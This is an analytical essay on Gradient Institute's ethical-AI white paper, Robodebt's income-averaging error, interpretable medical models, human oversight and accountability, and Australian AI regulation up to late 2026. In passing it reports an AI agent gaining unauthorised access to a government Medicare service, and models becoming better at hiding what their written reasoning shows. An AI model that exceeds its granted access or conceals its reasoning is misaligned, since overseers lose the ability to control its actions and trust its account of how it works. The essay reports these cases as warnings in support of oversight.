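Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. During those 13 fortnights the person receives a benefit of $500, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The person was entitled to all of it. But annual earnings of $26,000 average out at $1,000 a fortnight, and someone earning that much would be entitled to only

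500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and issues a demand for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although the true debt is zero.

The annual total is compatible with very different debts. If the person had earned all $26,000 while claiming the full benefit, the true debt would be $6,500, because earnings of $2,000 a fortnight reduce the benefit to nothing. The system could properly conclude from the annual figure only that the debt is between zero and $6,500, which might justify asking for payslips but not sending a bill.

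Gradient Institute suggests that an estimate of this uncertainty might have made officials more careful. It would have helped only if they had been willing to act on it, and the scheme's legal history makes the problem look worse than a missing calculation. On 27 November 2019, six days before the white paper came out, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy found that it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about $751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law.

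The 2021 settlement included $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total compensation to $587 million.

### Transparency and interpretability

Robodebt's formula could be explained in a few lines, so complexity did not cause its failure. The white paper distinguishes transparency, which means letting people outside the team that runs a system inspect it, from interpretability, which is how well a person can understand how the system reaches its outputs. A bank could make a huge neural network transparent by publishing its code, but few readers would learn why it refused a particular loan. The bank's staff could easily interpret a short points table, but it would not be transparent if the bank kept it secret.

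Gradient Institute supports both, within limits. Publishing code and data lets outsiders reproduce a system and test it on imaginary cases, but it can also expose private information and discourage companies from developing new methods. If a tax office published how it selects people for audit, tax evaders could learn how to avoid being audited. These risks are reasons to choose carefully what to disclose and to whom. For example, an auditor could examine the tax office's system without the public seeing it.

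Interpretability helps people challenge a decision or change its outcome. The paper contrasts two explanations for a refused loan. The first is that the applicant is statistically similar to people who did not repay. The second is that the applicant missed credit card payments and has had falling balances, and that a year without these problems would significantly improve their chances. The second is much more useful, but it is technically hard to produce an explanation that is simple and still describes the model accurately.

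The paper also presents interpretability and predictive power as a "fundamental design trade-off". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged this idea earlier in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, but the white paper does not address her argument. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or the number of previous convictions. People who understand a model can also find mistakes in it and in the data, and so improve its accuracy. Rudin also warned that a separate explanation of an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

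The pneumonia study offers a direct test. The newer model that Caruana and colleagues used calculates risk by adding up separate parts:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, *b* is a baseline, and each *f*ᵢ is a curve showing how one item, such as age or temperature, raises or lowers the risk. The last terms cover selected pairs of items, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw one that seems wrong. A baseline of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the score, which raises the risk to about 23% if everything else is average.

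The researchers compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each score below is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
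|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and almost exactly matched the best unreadable model on return to hospital. On the same pneumonia data, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so they were roughly level with the newer readable model. On another pneumonia data set, the networks had scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The 1990s researchers therefore faced a trade-off between accuracy and readability with the methods they had, but a better readable method later removed most or all of it on the data that Caruana and colleagues tested.

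Being able to read the model also helped Caruana and colleagues find a quirk in the data, as Rudin's argument would predict. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero. Readability is a matter of degree, though. The model for return to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to check, so the researchers ranked the terms that mattered most for each patient.

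These results weaken the white paper's general claim, at least for the kind of records that banks, hospitals and welfare agencies hold. Its narrower example, detecting cancer in images of tissue samples, is stronger because a single pixel means little by itself. "Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" argues that a highly accurate cancer detector can be the more ethical choice even if nobody can fully explain it.

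*Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* also points out that people are hard to interpret, since psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their decisions often do not match what influenced them. Language models that write out their reasoning raise a similar problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The written steps are therefore useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not a complete account.

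## Keeping human judgement and deciding who answers

In Gradient Institute's call centre example, a human operator might bend the rules for a bereaved pensioner, but a simple automated system would not. Gradient Institute had in mind software that could not take in a caller's story, but language models can, so the example needs to be reconsidered.

### Understanding a case and having the authority to decide it

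A call centre could now give a language model its rules and let it talk to customers. The model could recognise a sudden funeral as a good reason for late payment, even if nobody at the company had anticipated that case. This weakens the white paper's central claim that any moral consideration has to be in the objectives, data or constraints. The claim still holds in a loose sense, because the model learned about bereavement from its training data. But the claim's practical point was that designers had to foresee each consideration and put it in mathematical form, and the company's designers no longer have to do that.

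A human operator who recognises the pensioner's hardship can also change the due date and defend the choice to a supervisor. A model can change the date only if the company has connected it to the billing system. Developers such as OpenAI also train their models to put the deploying company's instructions above a customer's requests, so if the company firmly bans extensions, the model should refuse sympathetically. The company could instead tell the model to grant 30 days in cases of serious hardship, or to pass such callers to a person.

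How much authority to give the model depends on what its mistakes would cost. Say 1,000 callers a month ask for more time to pay a $300 bill, and 50 of them are in serious hardship. The model grants extensions to 45 of those 50, but also to 95 of the other 950 callers. About two-thirds of its 140 extensions go to people the company did not mean to help. At an annual interest rate of 10%, a 30-day extension costs about $2.50, so the 95 mistakes cost under $240. If the model could cancel bills, the same mistakes would cost $28,500. A company could sensibly let the model grant extensions and leave cancellations to its staff.

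It should enforce that limit in the billing system, because models do not always stay within their authority. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through other software, gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. That incident is reason enough not to rely on written instructions alone where a mistake would be expensive, although it does not show how often this happens.

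### What an overseer can catch

Gradient Institute recommends treating every AI system as a combination of human and machine, since AI can outperform experts at some predictions and still make mistakes that are obvious to a child. It also notes that this approach has a weakness, because the person overseeing a system may not know enough to evaluate its conclusions.

The health studies support that worry. The 1990s pneumonia team noticed the asthma pattern but missed two similar ones. At the hospital that used the cost-based risk score, doctors helped decide which patients joined the programme, yet Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the score's bias.

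Overseers sometimes lack the information they need to check a system's output. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes NarxCare, American software that flags patients who may be getting prescriptions from several doctors to hide an opioid addiction. Cancer patients also see several doctors, and in one study they accounted for 20% of the mistaken flags. The company did not clearly disclose how the software worked, so doctors could not tell whether it took cancer into account. A doctor who trusted a mistaken flag might refuse pain relief to someone who badly needed it.

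Even a knowledgeable reviewer can make a good system worse. If software gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and a reviewer reverses ten of the 100, including four of the five errors, the reviewer corrects four decisions and spoils six, so the number of errors rises from five to seven. When all errors are equally bad, reversals help only if more than half of them correct a mistake. The same reviewer might still be worth having if the errors they correct are much worse than the ones they introduce, for example if wrongly refusing a bereaved pensioner an extension is much worse than granting an undeserved one.

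Reviewers are more likely to help when they have information that the system lacked, and the person affected is often the best source of it. Caetano and colleagues therefore recommend "preemptive contestability", which means showing people the data and the provisional decision so they can point out mistakes before the decision takes effect. In their example, a motorist received a fine because a camera system had mistaken the text on someone's T-shirt for the car's number plate. The motorist also received the photos, and got the fine removed with a phone call.

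But a grieving pensioner may not have the energy to appeal. The white paper describes the same problem with legal rights to opt out of automated decisions, which mostly help people with the time and knowledge to use them. A company that relies on complaints to find its errors will miss many that affect people who lack that time or knowledge.

### Who should answer

Gradient Institute gives two reasons for holding a person or organisation accountable. People who have suffered harm can seek redress, and the threat of a lawsuit or losing office discourages harm. Senior managers may not understand the systems they are responsible for, but Gradient Institute rejects passing responsibility down to whoever understands the code. It compares this to letting the worker who rivets an aircraft's skin decide its safety margin.

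Responsibility can still fall to neither group. Caetano and colleagues explain that managers may feel unable to answer for software they do not understand, and developers for goals that managers set. They would normally hold accountable whoever has the power to delegate the decision to the system. At the call centre, this is the manager who would otherwise have delegated the decision to human operators, even if the company bought the system from a vendor.

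Caetano and colleagues point to the royal commission into Australia's banks and other financial firms, which reported in 2019. In at least two of its case studies on consumer lending, errors in automated systems affected customers for a long time without an accountable person noticing or adequately fixing them. They suggest that a purely human process might have exposed the errors sooner. This is plausible, but the case studies don't include a purely human process for comparison.

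*Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023) defines accountability more exactly. Someone is accountable if they have a clear area of responsibility and must explain their decisions to a body that has the right to demand explanations and may be able to impose penalties. A name on an organisation chart does not meet this definition, and neither does the way OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. The company emailed a generic public inbox three months after the event, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). A review later recommended compulsory reporting of "misaligned AI behaviour".

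### The institute's advice to organisations

The white paper offered no test for when a written objective is too poor to use. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* partly fills that gap with a questionnaire on whether AI suits a task. Three questions are critical: whether the organisation can measure how well the system meets its goal, whether it has set well-defined limits on the system's behaviour, and whether it can detect unintended side effects. The call centre would struggle with the question about limits because it never wrote down when staff should make exceptions. Organisations that go ahead should reward managers for ethical results as well as profit, commission independent audits, and document important design decisions. They should also consider a governance committee that managers can report problems to.

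The 2023 report, written for the government's National AI Centre, sets out 26 practices under the eight national ethics principles. Reid and colleagues identify who should carry out each practice and which tools can help. The board has to learn about the risks. The system's owner decides how to balance profit against ethical aims, and developers express that balance mathematically and explain what the mathematics leaves out. When someone contests a decision, a human must make the final ruling.

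A small business is unlikely to work through 26 practices. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (October 2025) has only six, which Gradient Institute developed with the centre. They replace the ten "guardrails" of a 2024 voluntary standard. The last column of the table applies the six practices to the call centre.

| Practice | Where to start | At the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of AI use and write a policy | Name the manager who answers for refused extensions |
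| Understand impacts | Identify who could suffer harm and give them a way to complain | Consider bereaved customers and offer a quick appeal |
| Measure and manage risks | Screen each use for serious risks | Treat decisions on bills as riskier than questions about opening hours |
| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems and disclose their use | Tell callers that they are talking to a machine |
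| Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test before use and keep monitoring | Try out hardship calls and track refusals |
| Maintain human control | Match oversight to the stakes and provide a way to override the system | Let staff reverse a refusal |

The advice is sensible but voluntary, and neither the 2022 report nor the six-practice guide offers evidence that organisations following it make fewer harmful decisions. In its *2025 Impact Report*, Gradient Institute calculates that it co-wrote or influenced 80% of the industry department's AI guidelines for business since 2019. That figure measures its influence on government, and the effect on customers is still unknown.

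The institute's most technical guide, published in August 2025, sets out a method for analysing the risks of several AI agents working together. A call centre, for example, might use one agent to talk to the customer, another to check the account and a third to approve the decision. Such agents can be unsafe as a group even if each is safe on its own. The method covers six kinds of failure: errors that spread from agent to agent, poor communication, weaknesses shared by agents built on the same model, excessive agreement, misjudgement of what other agents know or intend, and conflicting goals. Organisations using the method look for each kind and test in stages, starting where mistakes can do little damage.

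Extra checks can add little if the agents doing them share the same weaknesses. If three agents each miss 10% of wrongful refusals and their mistakes are independent, 1 wrongful refusal in 1,000 gets past all three. If they run on the same model and miss the same cases, 100 in 1,000 do. The method is designed for agents that a single organisation controls, so it would have been little help to the officials whose Medicare site an outside agent entered. Gradient Institute planned to extend the research to agents operating across organisations.

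### Regulating uses or regulating AI

In 2019 Gradient Institute argued against regulating AI as such. The term could cover a spreadsheet, a smart toaster or a system that selects taxpayers for audit, so a special tax or approval process for "AI systems" would treat very different risks alike. Governments regulate particular industries and products that use software, not software in general. The institute wanted governments to support existing regulators first, and to change specific laws where those regulators' powers fell short. This approach suited established industries that already had regulators, including the insurance business of IAG, which founded the institute, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

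"Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" also calls for technical experts to help write the rules, since companies can exploit the gap between ambiguous legal language and exact code. The institute's own 10% limit on the gap between profit margins on men and women is ambiguous in this way, so a firm could choose whichever interpretation cost it less.

Six years later the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, took a very similar position in its draft recommendations, which Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) reproduces. The commission argued that stable rules encourage investment in AI and so raise productivity. It said governments should ask how much harm each use of AI adds compared with the status quo, whether existing law covers that harm, and how to amend the law if it does not. They should write rules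 specific to AI only when they can neither adapt existing rules nor write rules that apply to any technology. The commission wanted the government to pause its proposed "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI until these reviews were complete.

The comparison with the status quo is a strong part of the commission's case. A biased loan officer and a biased model harm an applicant in much the same way, and if discrimination law covers both, the bank has no reason to choose one over the other to avoid rules.

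Gradient Institute accepted that this approach could work for narrow systems such as credit scoring, but not for advanced general-purpose AI. It pointed to three differences, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, people use these systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, and even developers understand little about how their models work internally. A review of how call centres use language models could be out of date before it was finished, and it would probably miss other dangers of the same models. For example, a chatbot that can write code could also produce malware, as the National AI Centre notes in the companion volume to its guidance.

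In practice, the institute and the commission disagreed mainly about whether it was safe to delay the guardrails while the reviews went on, a narrower dispute than the submission's tone suggests. The institute asked first for a national scientific body to study and monitor AI, and wrote that the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". It showed that the commission had assumed delay was safe without establishing this for advanced AI. But uncertainty about advanced AI also makes good rules hard to write, and the submission does not specify what evidence should trigger them.

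### Australian policy by late 2026

The guardrails would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on organisations that supply or use AI in high-impact settings. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, they came out of two and a half years of consultation, which found existing laws inadequate. The government then abandoned the proposal "with almost no explanation".

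The Australian government did create something close to the scientific body that Gradient Institute wanted. In November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute with $30 million over four years. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the new body is to test and monitor AI and advise existing regulators. Gradient Institute had argued for such a body since July 2023, but so had others, including the Business Council of Australia, as Information Age reported.

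Policy moved back towards compulsory rules in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his department. In its *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case called this a reversal and expected legislation in early 2027. However, Gilbert + Tobin reported in *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) that the first proposals mainly concerned the power and water that large data centres use. The government also made different ministers responsible for online safety, privacy, workplaces and consumer law, according to the Attorney-General's Department. This division resembles the white paper's sector-by-sector approach.

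The Medicare breach led to broader plans, and on 10 November 2026 Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose heavy penalties. Developers of the most advanced models would have to secure their systems, reduce major risks, report cybersecurity incidents and allow independent assessments. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules. These duties still depend on the planned legislation.

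They are aimed at developers, so they would do little for someone a bank or call centre treats unfairly. A smaller change affects those organisations sooner. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps make, decisions that could significantly affect people. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) explains that having a human review the output does not exempt them. The pensioner could learn from the company's privacy policy that a machine helps decide such requests, but the rule does not entitle them to have a person reconsider the refusal.
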